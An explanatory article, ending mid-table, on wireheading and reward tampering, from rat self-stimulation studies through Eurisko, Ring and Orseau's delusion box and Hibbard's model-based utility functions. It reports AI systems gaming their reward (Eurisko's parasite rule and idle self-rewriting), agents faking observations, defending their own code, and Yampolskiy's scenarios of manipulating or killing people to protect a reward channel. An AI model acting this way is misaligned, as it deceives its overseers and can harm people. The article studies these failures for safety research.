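# Wireheading, the delusion box and reward function tampering

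## Rat self-stimulation and the idea of wireheading, 1954 to 2008

Wireheading means raising one's own reward by acting on the mechanism that produces it, instead of doing the things that are normally rewarded. The word comes from brain research. In the 1950s, experimenters ran wires into rats' brains, gave each rat a lever that switched on a small current, and found that some rats pressed it for hours. Artificial intelligence researchers adopted the word for a machine that does something similar with the numbers that guide its behavior. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, defines it as "triggering the reward system directly", but other authors define it differently.

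The problem concerns anyone who uses reward to control an agent's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a standard method of building AI systems, the designer writes a rule that gives the agent a number at each step, rather than specifying the behaviour directly. The agent learns whatever behaviour makes the expected sum of those numbers large. This works well as long as doing the task is the best way to get a large sum, but a sufficiently capable agent may find a better way.

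### From world state to reward signal

A simple chain runs from the world to the agent and back:

world state → observation → reward function → reward signal → agent's action → new world state

For a robot vacuum cleaner, the world state includes where the dirt lies. The observation is the information the robot receives from its surroundings at each step, here a camera picture. The reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a number, such as one point for every clean patch of floor in the picture, and that number is the reward signal. The robot acts, the floor changes, and the cycle repeats. In some models the observation also includes the reward, which matters in the delusion box, Ring and Orseau's 2011 model of an agent that can rewrite its own observations.

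The robot can raise its reward signal by vacuuming the floor, but it could also raise the signal while leaving the floor dirty. It could hold a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera, so that the reward function works correctly but on false information. It could rewrite the reward function so that it gives every picture the maximum reward, or leave the function alone and overwrite its output. If people train the reward function with their feedback, the robot could manipulate them.

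Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call such interference reward tampering. They distinguish the implemented reward function, the one actually running, from the intended one, which would reward what the designer wants. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. Tampering can meet both conditions even though nobody gave the agent a preference for it.

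Some authors write about a utility function instead of a reward function. An agent uses a utility function to score possible histories or outcomes when it chooses actions, and the function need not include a reward signal.

### Olds and Milner's fifteen rats

James Olds and Peter Milner, working at McGill University, planned to explore a region of the midbrain thought to control sleep, not to look for a reward mechanism, according to Olds's own account, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*. The National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999) describe how the plan changed while Olds was using a hand-held button to give a rat quarter-second bursts of current as it wandered in an open field. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock.

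In the experiment that followed, the rats controlled the switch. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, tested 15 male rats with electrodes in different places. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* describes the procedure. Each rat spent three hours a day in a box with a lever that delivered current, then half an hour with the current off, for two to four days. The voltage varied from rat to rat, between 0.5 and 5 volts. The experimenters divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted an interval as "responding" if the rat responded at least once. The percentages therefore measure how steadily a rat kept pressing the lever, and are a poor measure of how fast it pressed.

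| Electrode site | Rats | Time responding, current on | Time responding, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |
| Cingulate | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

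The famous result rests mainly on the four rats in the top row, whose electrodes were in the septal area, a group of cells in the middle of the forebrain. These rats pressed the lever far more when the current was on than when it was off. Five of the nine sites were tested in only one rat each, so the map of sites was rough. The two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate did not press the lever when the current was on and pressed it occasionally when it was off, as one would expect if the current was unpleasant.

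Olds and Milner concluded, in behavioural terms, that stimulation at many sites is rewarding "in the sense that the experimental animal will stimulate itself", as quoted in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. They called the control that septal stimulation gave over the animal extreme, "possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward" in earlier animal work. Lever presses could not show how the current felt to the rat.

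### The grid, the missing sleep and the starving rats

Later accounts of the 1954 experiment are more dramatic, but most of their details come from other experiments, and some are wrong as a general description. Yampolskiy writes that the rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, lost all interest in sex, sleep, food and water, and died early. Everitt and colleagues cite the 1954 paper as a real case of reward function tampering and describe the rats as "even forgetting to eat and sleep".

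*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviewed the grid experiments four years later. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross a floor that shocked its feet to earn three more at the opposite lever. The experimenters raised the shock until the rat gave up. Well-fed rats endured far more pain to reach the stimulation than rats deprived of food for 24 hours endured to reach food. Olds estimated that the drive for stimulation was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as that hunger.

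The same article reports the pressing rates that people usually have in mind. With no current, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box. After that, they pressed it about five times an hour or less. With a rewarding current, the rate rose to 200 an hour or more. Rats with electrodes towards the back of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, often pressed about 5,000 times an hour, and rats with electrodes in one part of the midbrain pressed as many as 7,000 times an hour.

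Olds let rats press the pedal for 48 hours at a stretch. One with a hypothalamic electrode put off sleep for 26 hours, pressing more than 2,000 times an hour, then slept, woke and resumed at the same rate. Rats with forebrain electrodes did not sustain such pressing. One with an electrode in the septal area, the region that had made the 1954 paper famous, pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the whole day. Olds called this genuine satiation.

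The claim about food has better support, though again not from the 1954 experiment. Those rats ate normally outside the box, and none of them starved; Olds and Milner killed them all afterwards to locate the electrodes. The evidence comes from later experiments that made rats choose between food and the current, including one by Routtenberg and Lindy in 1965. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015) summarises this work as showing that rats with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, chose the current over food even when the choice led to starvation. *Dopamine and Beyond* (2022), a review of self-stimulation research, also reports that rats prefer the current to food and water.

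The 2015 study claims that its results "unambiguously refute" the old idea. Its experimenters stimulated the same tract continuously for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, steadied within one to three weeks and then gained weight with the current still running. This is good evidence that the current does not in itself ruin an animal's health or abolish its appetite. Olds had already found sites where stimulation made rats eat more, in one case by almost half. But the 2015 study is poor evidence about choice, because the rats received the current whatever they did and never had to leave a lever to eat. A rat that starves at the lever seems to do so because it spends its time pressing instead of eating.

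The popular retelling is partly true, but it presents several experiments as one. Rats with electrodes in certain places will neglect food to the point of death when the set-up forces them to choose between food and stimulation, but the rats in the 1954 experiment did not do this.

### Electrodes in people

Human patients could describe how the stimulation felt. In the 1950s, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began a controversial programme of implanting electrodes in institutionalised patients, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. His paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two patients who could stimulate themselves. Its main finding was that patients would press at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response", which does not fit the picture of the blissful wirehead.

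HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a small stimulator with a counter that logged which buttons he pressed over seventeen weeks. He favoured the button that stimulated his septal region. It made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, which was a sensible reason to press it.

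Two decades later, *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy and colleagues, 1986) described a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Her doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, and she discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), a Mind Hacks blog post that Everitt and colleagues cite beside the medical paper, quotes the clinical description at length. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She frequently tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged to have her access limited, but soon afterwards demanded the stimulator back. She continued even though her heart rhythm was disturbed, and in the later years of use she had anxiety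 attacks and became almost completely inactive.

Pleasure alone does not explain why a person would beg someone to take the device away and then demand its return. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, distinguish wanting, the pull that a reward exerts on behaviour, from liking, the pleasure itself. A large and widely distributed brain system generates wanting, and a smaller set of "hedonic hotspots" generates liking. They suggest that the classic pleasure electrodes may not have produced pleasure. According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), wanting a drug grows as addiction develops, while liking need not change in either direction. Yampolskiy's remark that people believe direct stimulation to be the most pleasurable experience possible is therefore weak support for the analogy with machines, though the analogy does not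 depend on it.

### How far the rat resembles a machine

A rat that stimulates its own brain and a program that writes its own score both get a reward signal without the events that normally produce it. Ordinarily a rat finds food, tastes it, and something in its brain registers a reward that makes the rat more likely to repeat what it did. The electrode's current enters at or near the reward signal, skipping the earlier steps. Olds had evidence that the current worked through the brain's normal reward machinery. At some sites hungry rats pressed the lever faster than full ones, and one castrated rat stopped pressing when its hormone level fell and resumed when injections restored it.

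The worry about wireheading in machines is that they would stop doing the task, or do harm in protecting the reward signal, and they could do either without feeling pleasure. A reward signal is a number that shapes what an agent does, which makes it closer to wanting than to liking. Yampolskiy knows of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain in the human sense.

The analogy is much weaker on how the agent gains access to its reward. The experimenters implanted the wire and connected the lever, and the rat only had to learn to press it, as it would have for food. Pressing the lever was the rat's assigned task, not a way to avoid one. The rats did remember where the reward was and go to get it. In one of Olds's maze experiments, they took over 100 seconds on their first run of the first day and 12 seconds on their first run of the fourth, without any stimulation beforehand to motivate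 them. But they had not worked out that a reward circuit exists and that a wire would reach it. Portenoy's patient came closer, because she understood what the device was for and tried to increase its output, although she had not arranged the implant either.

The rat experiments therefore show that a learner will keep using a shortcut to reward once it has one, sometimes doing itself great harm. They cannot show whether it will look for a shortcut and build one if necessary.

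### Eurisko

An early machine case, Eurisko, is closer to that second question. Douglas Lenat developed the program in the late 1970s and described it in 1983. It searched for interesting discoveries in many fields using heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could change its own heuristics and goals as it ran. Yampolskiy recounts two incidents and says he has no other historical examples.

The program Eurisko rated its rules by how often each contributed to a desirable outcome, using a list of the rules that had proposed each success. A rule then arose whose only action was to find highly rated rules and add itself to the list of those that had proposed them. This falsified the record used to calculate ratings but left the rating formula unchanged. Steve Omohundro, who retold the story in 2008, called it a "parasite" rule and said it achieved a very high rating because it appeared to have contributed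 to every success.

The other incident was more fundamental because Eurisko changed the reward function itself instead of faking a result. Lenat would leave the program running overnight and often found it "dead" in the morning. It had modified its own standards to rate "making no errors at all" as highly as productive new discoveries. A program that does nothing makes no errors, so Eurisko met its new goal by sitting idle for the rest of the night.

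Eurisko is a better precedent than the rat in one respect, because nobody gave it the equivalent of an electrode. Lenat writes that the program would "decide" to commit suicide, but in both stories it need not have predicted the effects of its changes. Eurisko altered its rules, and its own ratings favoured some of the alterations. This kind of search can find a flaw in the scoring by chance and then keep exploiting it. Both stories are brief recollections of a single system, with no count of how often such things happened.

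Lenat's remedy was to separate the reward function's code from the code that Eurisko could modify. This directly addresses the rewritten standards. Whether it also addresses the parasite is less clear, because a protected rating program can still read a list that other code has altered.

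## Ring and Orseau's delusion box, 2011

Eurisko seems to have found its shortcuts by accident, but an agent that plans ahead could work out what a shortcut would do before taking it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what such an agent would choose. They imagined four ideal agents with different aims and offered each a "delusion box" that it could use to rewrite its own observations. They argue that three of the four would use it. They then let the environment rewrite the agents' code as well, and argue that an agent built to maximise reward would behave like one built only to survive.

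### AIXI and its four variants

All four agents are versions of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describes how the model combines two older theories, one for predicting an unknown sequence and one for choosing actions when the probabilities are known. AIXI treats the world as a computer program that takes in actions and puts out observations. The correct program is unknown, so AIXI starts with all of them and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program gets 1/2,048. AIXI discards any program whose output disagrees with its observations, then picks the action with the highest expected reward under the remaining weights.

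No computer could carry out this calculation. The model is useful as a limiting case because, if such an agent goes wrong, the cause can't be a lack of intelligence.

Ring and Orseau keep this framework but vary the utility function, which they apply to the agent's history of actions and observations, and the horizon function, which sets how much each future step counts.

| Agent | What earns utility | Which future steps count |
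|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal, from 0 to 1, which arrives as part of the observation | All steps up to a fixed limit, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once | Each step counts half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly | All steps up to a fixed limit, equally |
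| Knowledge-seeking | More utility the less weight remains on programs that fit its history | Only one step, a fixed distance ahead |

Each learning agent has an "optimal" counterpart that knows the true environment from the start. Ring and Orseau expect the learner to end up acting like its counterpart, and several of their arguments cover only the counterpart. They call their conclusions "statements" and the support for them "arguments", reserving "theorem" and "proof" for something more rigorous. These labels are fair, since some of the arguments are short derivations and others give good reasons to expect a result without proving it.

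### How the box works

Ring and Orseau divide the environment in two. The inner environment is where things really happen, and the delusion box sits between it and the agent. The agent's action *a* therefore has two parts: a program *d* for the box to run, and an ordinary action *aᵉ* on the inner environment. The inner environment responds with an observation *oᵉ*, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives

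o = d(a, oᵉ)

instead of *oᵉ*. At the start the box passes everything through unchanged, so an agent that leaves it alone sees the world as it is.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner receives its score along with each camera picture. It might roll forward as its ordinary action and give the box the program "leave the picture alone and change the score to the maximum". The box stands for any mechanism that alters what the agent receives. Ring and Orseau mention an agent reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward. In their model, this is equivalent to holding a photograph in front of the camera, though Everitt and colleagues later put the two in separate classes.

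The box is tempting because the paper assumes that the agent loses nothing by using it and that the inner environment cannot read the program the agent sends to the box. The paper also assumes that the agent has already explored enough to believe the box exists with whatever probability, written P(DB), the argument needs. The arguments therefore address only whether an agent would use a shortcut it believes in. Like the rat experiments, they leave open whether it would find one.

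### Three agents that use it

The reinforcement learner is the simplest case because its reward is part of its observation, and the box can set that part to 1. The only uncertainty is whether the box exists. Let *r* be the average reward per step that the agent expects if the box exists but goes unused.

If the agent tries to use the box, it can expect at least P(DB) × 1, even supposing that a failed attempt earns nothing. If it does not try, it can expect at most P(DB) × r + (1 − P(DB)) × 1. The last term is deliberately generous to honest work, since it supposes that in a world with no box the agent would earn a perfect reward. The second expression simplifies to 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r), so using the box is certainly better when

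P(DB) > 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r)

P(DB) × (2 − r) > 1

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will use it once it is about 67% sure that the box exists (1/1.5). One that averages 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure (1/1.1). These are upper limits, so the agent may switch sooner. If it expected the same *r* whether or not the box existed, and nothing from a failed attempt, it would switch once P(DB) exceeded *r*, which is 50% and 90% in the two examples.

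High rewards for the task delay the agent's switch to the delusion box but don't prevent it. Once the agent is sure enough that the box gives a reward of 1, it will choose the box over any task with a lower average reward.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal to tamper with, but its goal is a condition on its observations, which the box can fake. Let *n* be the length of the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal, and *l* the number of actions needed to reach the goal without the box. The value of success halves with every step of delay, so using the box is worth at least P(DB) × 2⁻ⁿ and reaching the goal without it is worth at most 2⁻ˡ. The agent therefore uses the box by the time P(DB) > 2ⁿ⁻ˡ.

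Suppose the vacuum cleaner's goal is to receive one picture of a clean floor. Cleaning the floor takes five steps, while the box can supply the picture in one. The threshold is then 2¹⁻⁵, or 1/16, so the robot will try the box even if it assigns only a 7% probability to the box existing. The threshold is this low largely because each step of delay halves the picture's value. If each step reduced the value by 1% instead, the threshold would be about 96%. A robot certain that the box exists would still prefer it as the quicker route, but the paper's remark that the condition is "easily satisfiable" depends heavily on the halving.

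The prediction-seeking agent does best in a world it can predict, and the delusion box can provide one. The argument depends on how many errors the agent must make before it knows about the box. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the weight of the remaining programs, so the agent needs roughly as many errors as there are halvings between the starting weight and the weight of the true environment. If the true environment has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, that means about 1,000 errors. But the environments that contain a delusion box have more combined weight than the true one alone. If their combined weight is 2⁻²⁰, about 20 errors will convince the agent that it is in one of them. It can then set the box to output only zeros, which it will always predict correctly.

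With the delusion box, the reinforcement learner needs to falsify only the reward. It can leave the rest of the observation unchanged and still see the world accurately. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker are scored on the observation itself, so to fake success they generally have to replace what the inner environment sends, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learner to a drug user who can still reason and perceive, and think the two blinded agents are more like people.

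A reinforcement learner with a permanent reward of 1 also has no reason to prefer any action in the inner environment, because all actions score the same. It has stopped doing its task, but it has no motive to harm anyone. In the second half of the paper, it gains such a motive.

### Why the knowledge-seeker declines

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is the negative of the total weight of the programs that still fit its history. It gains by ruling programs out, so it looks for observations it cannot already predict, which makes it nearly the reverse of the prediction-seeker.

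The delusion box does not help a knowledge-seeking agent rule out possible environments. Observations that the agent makes up for itself rule out nothing about the inner environment, so while it uses the box, the total weight of the environments still consistent with its observations can never fall below the combined weight of all environments that contain a box. Observing the inner environment can reduce the total further, towards the weight of the true program. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeker "will not consistently use the delusion box". This wording allows for occasional use, which might teach the agent something about the box.

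Asked for an intuitive explanation in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau said that an agent cannot add new knowledge to its surroundings, because it already knows whatever it would add. It can easily fake rewards, however, by adding them to its surroundings. He was "not 100% sure", but suspected that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function protected against such faking.

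### When the environment can rewrite the agent

Ring and Orseau next introduce a danger that the earlier agents did not face. They place the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. An imaginary, infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs the code. They call the danger mortality, because an agent whose code has changed may no longer be able to pursue its aim.

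For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. This agent explores a little, because understanding the world helps it avoid danger, but in some environments it stops exploring for good. Suppose a certain action makes the environment delete the agent's code for one step and then restore it. After enough experience, the agent will never try that action again, so it will never find out if the action later becomes harmless.

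Ring and Orseau then argue that, in a special case with strong assumptions, the optimal reinforcement learner is equivalent to this survival agent. The agent knows its environment, and its code can be only the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The true reward also appears in the part of the observation that the agent leaves alone, so faking the reward hides no information.

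Under these conditions, the agent keeps the box set to a reward of 1 while its original code is running. If the simpleton replaces that code, the reward is 0. These are the same values the survival agent's utility function assigns. The two agents also share a horizon function, so they choose the same actions.

The result depends on what the simpleton does with the box, because if it left the reward at 1, the original agent would lose nothing by being replaced and would have no reason to resist. The companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), describes almost this situation, the "Simpleton Gambit", where a trusted scientist offers you an operation that will make you happy for ever and "as intelligent as a stone". The environment can read the agent's code but not modify it, so the agent must make the change itself. The reinforcement learner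 accepts once its probability that the offer is genuine exceeds 1/(2 − r), the same threshold as for the delusion box, with nearly the same derivation.

A reinforcement learner thus guards its code in one paper and gives it up in the other, in both cases because of the reward. Survival is an instrumental goal for this agent, which pursues it only as long as its reward depends on staying intact. Ring and Orseau say that real-world reinforcement learners with a delusion box can behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", and they expect learning agents to do the same in the limit. Their argument establishes this for only one case with two possible programs, though it is plausible wherever losing control of the code also means losing control of the box.

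Orseau and Ring argue that an agent free to edit itself will not wreck itself if the environment cannot see its code. Such an agent judges any future version of itself by its present utility function, so it has no reason to create a worse one. The gambit works only because the environment rewards the damage. Everitt (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, later stated more generally that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates its consequences and evaluates the future with its current utility function.

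Eliezer Yudkowsky made an informal version of the argument about AIXI six years before the delusion box, in a mailing list message titled *Technical definitions of FAI* (Yudkowsky, 2005). He warned that a self-improving AIXI might redefine its "reward channel" as an internal counter that it could easily increase, instead of the button its designers had attached. Even if everything worked as Hutter specified, he wrote, AIXI would reshape everything within its reach to keep the reward channel at its maximum, "with absolutely no other considerations (like human lives) taken into account".

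The first half of Ring and Orseau's paper formalizes seizing the channel. The survival result gives an agent a motive to defend it, though in a much smaller world than Yudkowsky had in mind. Ring and Orseau come closest to his worry when they discuss the mortal goal-seeker, which might look for a safe place before turning to the box. They suggest it could make itself safe by hiding, negotiating with the environment or "eliminating threats".

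The blinded agents face a harder problem once they are mortal. The prediction-seeker in particular can spot danger only by looking at the world, but looking leads to prediction errors. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma" and think the agent may choose the box anyway.

The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, because it needs its intelligence to keep choosing informative actions. But it never becomes a pure survival agent, because it may learn nothing by merely staying intact. The reinforcement learner, by contrast, is guaranteed a full reward as long as it stays intact.

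### Is the knowledge-seeker a good design?

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent "may be best suited" to artificial general intelligence. Their own companion paper gives one reason for doubt. Although the agent cannot fake knowledge for itself, an environment can still get it to accept the Simpleton Gambit by offering it real knowledge. For example, an environment could produce very complex observations if the agent makes itself a simpleton, and very simple ones if it does not. Once the agent has learned nearly everything the simple observations can teach it, it makes itself a simpleton because that is the only remaining source of knowledge. Its utility function counts the programs that its history has ruled out, and a simpleton's history can rule out programs just as well.

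Random noise causes a different problem. In a deterministic world every surprise carries information about which world it is, but in a world with real randomness the 2011 agent can mistake noise for information. Orseau told Muehlhauser that it might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". Each random flicker rules out the programs that predicted a different flicker, so the agent's utility rises even though it has learned nothing that helps it predict the next one. Orseau conceded that one could well call this self-delusion, although the agent's main attraction was its resistance to delusion.

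In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter answered the problem by changing what the agent counts as knowledge. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares the two kinds of agent. The entropy-seeking agent, which descends from the 2011 work, maximises surprise, while the newer, information-seeking agent maximises the expected change in its beliefs about which environment it is in.

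A coin toss and a sealed envelope show the difference between the entropy-seeking agent and the information-seeking agent. If an agent already knows that a coin is fair, each toss brings one bit of surprise but doesn't change its beliefs, because all its hypotheses gave heads the same probability. If an envelope is equally likely to contain a red card or a blue one, opening it also brings one bit of surprise, but it rules out one of the agent's two hypotheses. The entropy-seeking agent values the toss and the envelope equally and can keep tossing the coin forever, while the information-seeking agent opens the envelope and ignores the coin.

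Orseau and colleagues show that their agent does not treat noise as information, which is a good answer to the problem of the detuned television. They also show that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps, and in their toy experiments it behaved as they expected. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the two measures coincide in a deterministic world, so the change makes no difference there.

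A knowledge-seeking utility function does not give the agent a specific task. Orseau presents this as a virtue in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, because the agent needs no teacher or rewards and explores its whole world as well as possible. But such an agent would clean a floor only if doing so were informative, and it would not be after the first few times. The utility function also does not penalize an experiment that wrecks the house.

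Ring and Orseau are right that the knowledge-seeker behaves "in accordance with its design", but its advantage over the other three agents is smaller than it looks. Those agents fail because their designers wanted them to achieve something in the world but scored them on their observations. The knowledge-seeker avoids this mismatch because its designers only wanted it to learn about the world. Orseau suspects that no other worthwhile utility function of this type is safe from faking. If he is right, an agent that does useful work will need to be scored on something other than its raw observations. Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard both proposed ways to do that. Hibbard's is a utility function calculated from the agent's own model of the environment, which he defends in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*.

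## Yampolskiy's 2014 survey and the dispute over whether capable agents would wirehead

Other researchers shared Hibbard and Dewey's view. In 2014 Yampolskiy described a consensus that an agent able to predict the consequences of changing itself would choose not to wirehead, but he thought the consensus was premature.

### Why a capable agent might refuse

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro imagines a chess-playing robot with a register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility function is the number in the register, it can increase that number without playing chess. Omohundro compares this to the rat at its lever. If the utility function is instead the number of games the robot really wins, increasing the register adds no utility. In a passage from Omohundro's 2008 paper that Yampolskiy quotes, the robot models a version of itself that spends its time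 incrementing the counter, sees that this version wins no more games, and works hard to avoid becoming it.

The argument assumes both that an agent judges any change to itself by the goals it has before the change and that this agent's goals concern chess. A robot whose goal is only to have a large number in its register can preserve that goal and still cheat to achieve it.

Dewey's version, from a 2011 paper that Yampolskiy also quotes, concerns an agent that uses a utility function U to score its whole history of interaction. The agent could replace U, but it would use the current U to decide whether to do so, and replacing U is unlikely to lead to a history that the current U scores highly. The agent could also tamper with its sensors, but Dewey answers that this would leave evidence in the history, and a properly designed U would then discount what the sensors reported. This answer depends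 heavily on U being properly designed. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker also scores histories with its present utility function, but it uses the delusion box because that function doesn't account for the tampering.

### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, tried to build that awareness into the design. He began with the example of his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy, based on a model of the world he had inferred from what he had seen and heard. Watching a film would change what he saw but not what he believed about the dogs.

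His agent works in two steps. It first learns a model of its environment by looking for the program *q* that maximises

P(h | q) × ρ(q)

where *h* is its history of actions and observations, P(h | q) is the probability that the program would produce that history, and ρ(q) is a starting weight that favours short programs. It then scores the history by what the model implies about the hidden state of the world:

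u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here *z* is one possible history of the model's internal states. The agent works out the utility of each and averages them by probability.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner gets a utility of 1 if the floor is clean and 0 if it is dirty, and its model gives a 20% chance that the floor is clean. Its expected utility is then 0.2. If it holds a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera, that action is in its history, so the model doesn't count the picture as evidence about the floor, and the expected utility stays at 0.2. Vacuuming might raise it to 0.9. This is why Hibbard insists that the utility function must depend on actions as well as observations.

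He works through two toy worlds. In the first, the agent can see a switch that holds its value for three steps out of four and takes a random value on the fourth. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. It averages (3 × 1 + 0.5)/4, or 0.875, while it watches the switch. If it keeps its delusion box on, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off. In the second world, the agent must infer a variable it never sees from two that it does. A 1% chance of disruption at each step makes old information unreliable, so the agent again does better if it keeps watching.

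These agents decline the delusion box because it would stop them from observing their environment. But both tasks consist of guessing a fact that the agent's actions cannot change, whereas a task like cleaning a floor requires the agent to change its environment. Hibbard acknowledges that examples are not a general proof. He also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing by continuing to observe.

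He does prove separately that an agent will not modify itself if it always picks the combination of next action and future policy that its present utility function rates highest. If a rewritten version of the agent scored strictly higher by that function, the original pick would not have been the best, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes that the agent changes only for a strict improvement, that it discounts the future at a constant rate and that the environment can neither read nor alter its program.

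Hibbard points out that the proof does not depend on a model-based utility function, so it also applies to reinforcement learners. A reinforcement learner could keep its utility function intact and still use the delusion box. Ring and Orseau make a similar point in a footnote about the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. They note that this safeguard would not stop an agent from using the box.

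### What the scheme costs

Hibbard's scheme makes the utility function much harder to write, because the designer must write it before the agent has learned its model and so can only describe what the agent should look for. In one of Hibbard's examples, the function equals 1 when "John Smith is healthy". The agent must later find things in its model that match John Smith and his health. If it finds no match, it fails or keeps searching. The method also cannot start unless the designer already knows something about the environment.

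The agent also needs a training period in which a different utility function makes it explore. No known algorithm finds the best model, so a real agent would have to use an approximation. In his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard adds that the model depends on the agent's entire history, so a utility function defined by the model must also depend on that history. What counts as "John Smith" may therefore change as the agent learns.

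An inaccurate model would defeat the scheme, but this does not worry Hibbard much. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he says that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

An accurate model of the world is not enough to prevent wireheading either. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter consider agents whose utility depends on the state of the world, including whether the agent has clamped its own reward to 1. If utility equals the reward received, an agent that understands its world perfectly will seek out states where the clamp is on, because they score highest. If utility depends only on the rest of the state, the agent has no incentive to delude itself. The same distinction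 applies to Omohundro's chess example, where an agent could value the number in a register or the games themselves. Intelligence helps an agent achieve what its utility function describes, but it does not correct a utility function that the designer specified badly.

### What Yampolskiy counts as wireheading

Yampolskiy applies the idea of wireheading to more than electrodes. His human examples include drugs (even caffeine), counterfeit money, paid product reviews, contraception, and students who copy assignments or hack school computers to change their grades. In each case, he says, people pursue the reward directly and skip the productive behaviour. The list shows how ordinary the problem is, but it groups acts that work in different ways, since a drug acts on the user's own brain, while a forger deceives other people without changing his own desires.

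Yampolskiy lists several ways a machine might wirehead. Most simply, it might simulate the press of its reward button. It might rewrite its reward function to reward something easy, or raise the reward for an action from one point to a million, until it does nothing but adjust its rewards. It might manipulate the people it serves, or kill them to secure its reward channel. It might even convert the matter of the universe into memory to store an ever larger reward. This last method requires a reward with no upper limit, so Ring and Orseau's agents, whose reward cannot exceed 1, would gain nothing from it.

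Some of the routes to wireheading that Yampolskiy lists need no tampering. A machine may repeat one simple action forever because it earns a little reward each time, much as scripts collect points in online games. In that case the reward function works as written, but the designer chose it badly. Yampolskiy also lists "ontological crises", in which an agent revises its picture of the world so thoroughly that its old reward function no longer applies. Such a crisis would normally be accidental, though he suggests that a clever agent might cause one deliberately.

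Yampolskiy calls the delusion box "indirect wireheading" because the agent changes its sensory inputs to fool the reward function. The label fits the goal-seeker, which fakes the evidence that it has succeeded, but it fits the reinforcement learner poorly, because that agent uses the box to set its reward directly. Hibbard calls the reinforcement learner's case a precise analogy to the rats in the wireheading experiments.

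Yampolskiy also misdescribes the reinforcement learner, writing that it will use the box "to modify its code". In Ring and Orseau's argument it modifies its inputs, and at that stage of their paper nothing can alter its code. The mistake affects the wider dispute because an argument that agents will refuse to rewrite themselves does not cover an agent that leaves its code alone and fakes its inputs.

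### His verdicts on the remedies

Yampolskiy reviews the proposed remedies and finds most of them unreliable, especially against a superintelligent machine.

| Remedy | How it would work | Yampolskiy's verdict |
|---|---|---|
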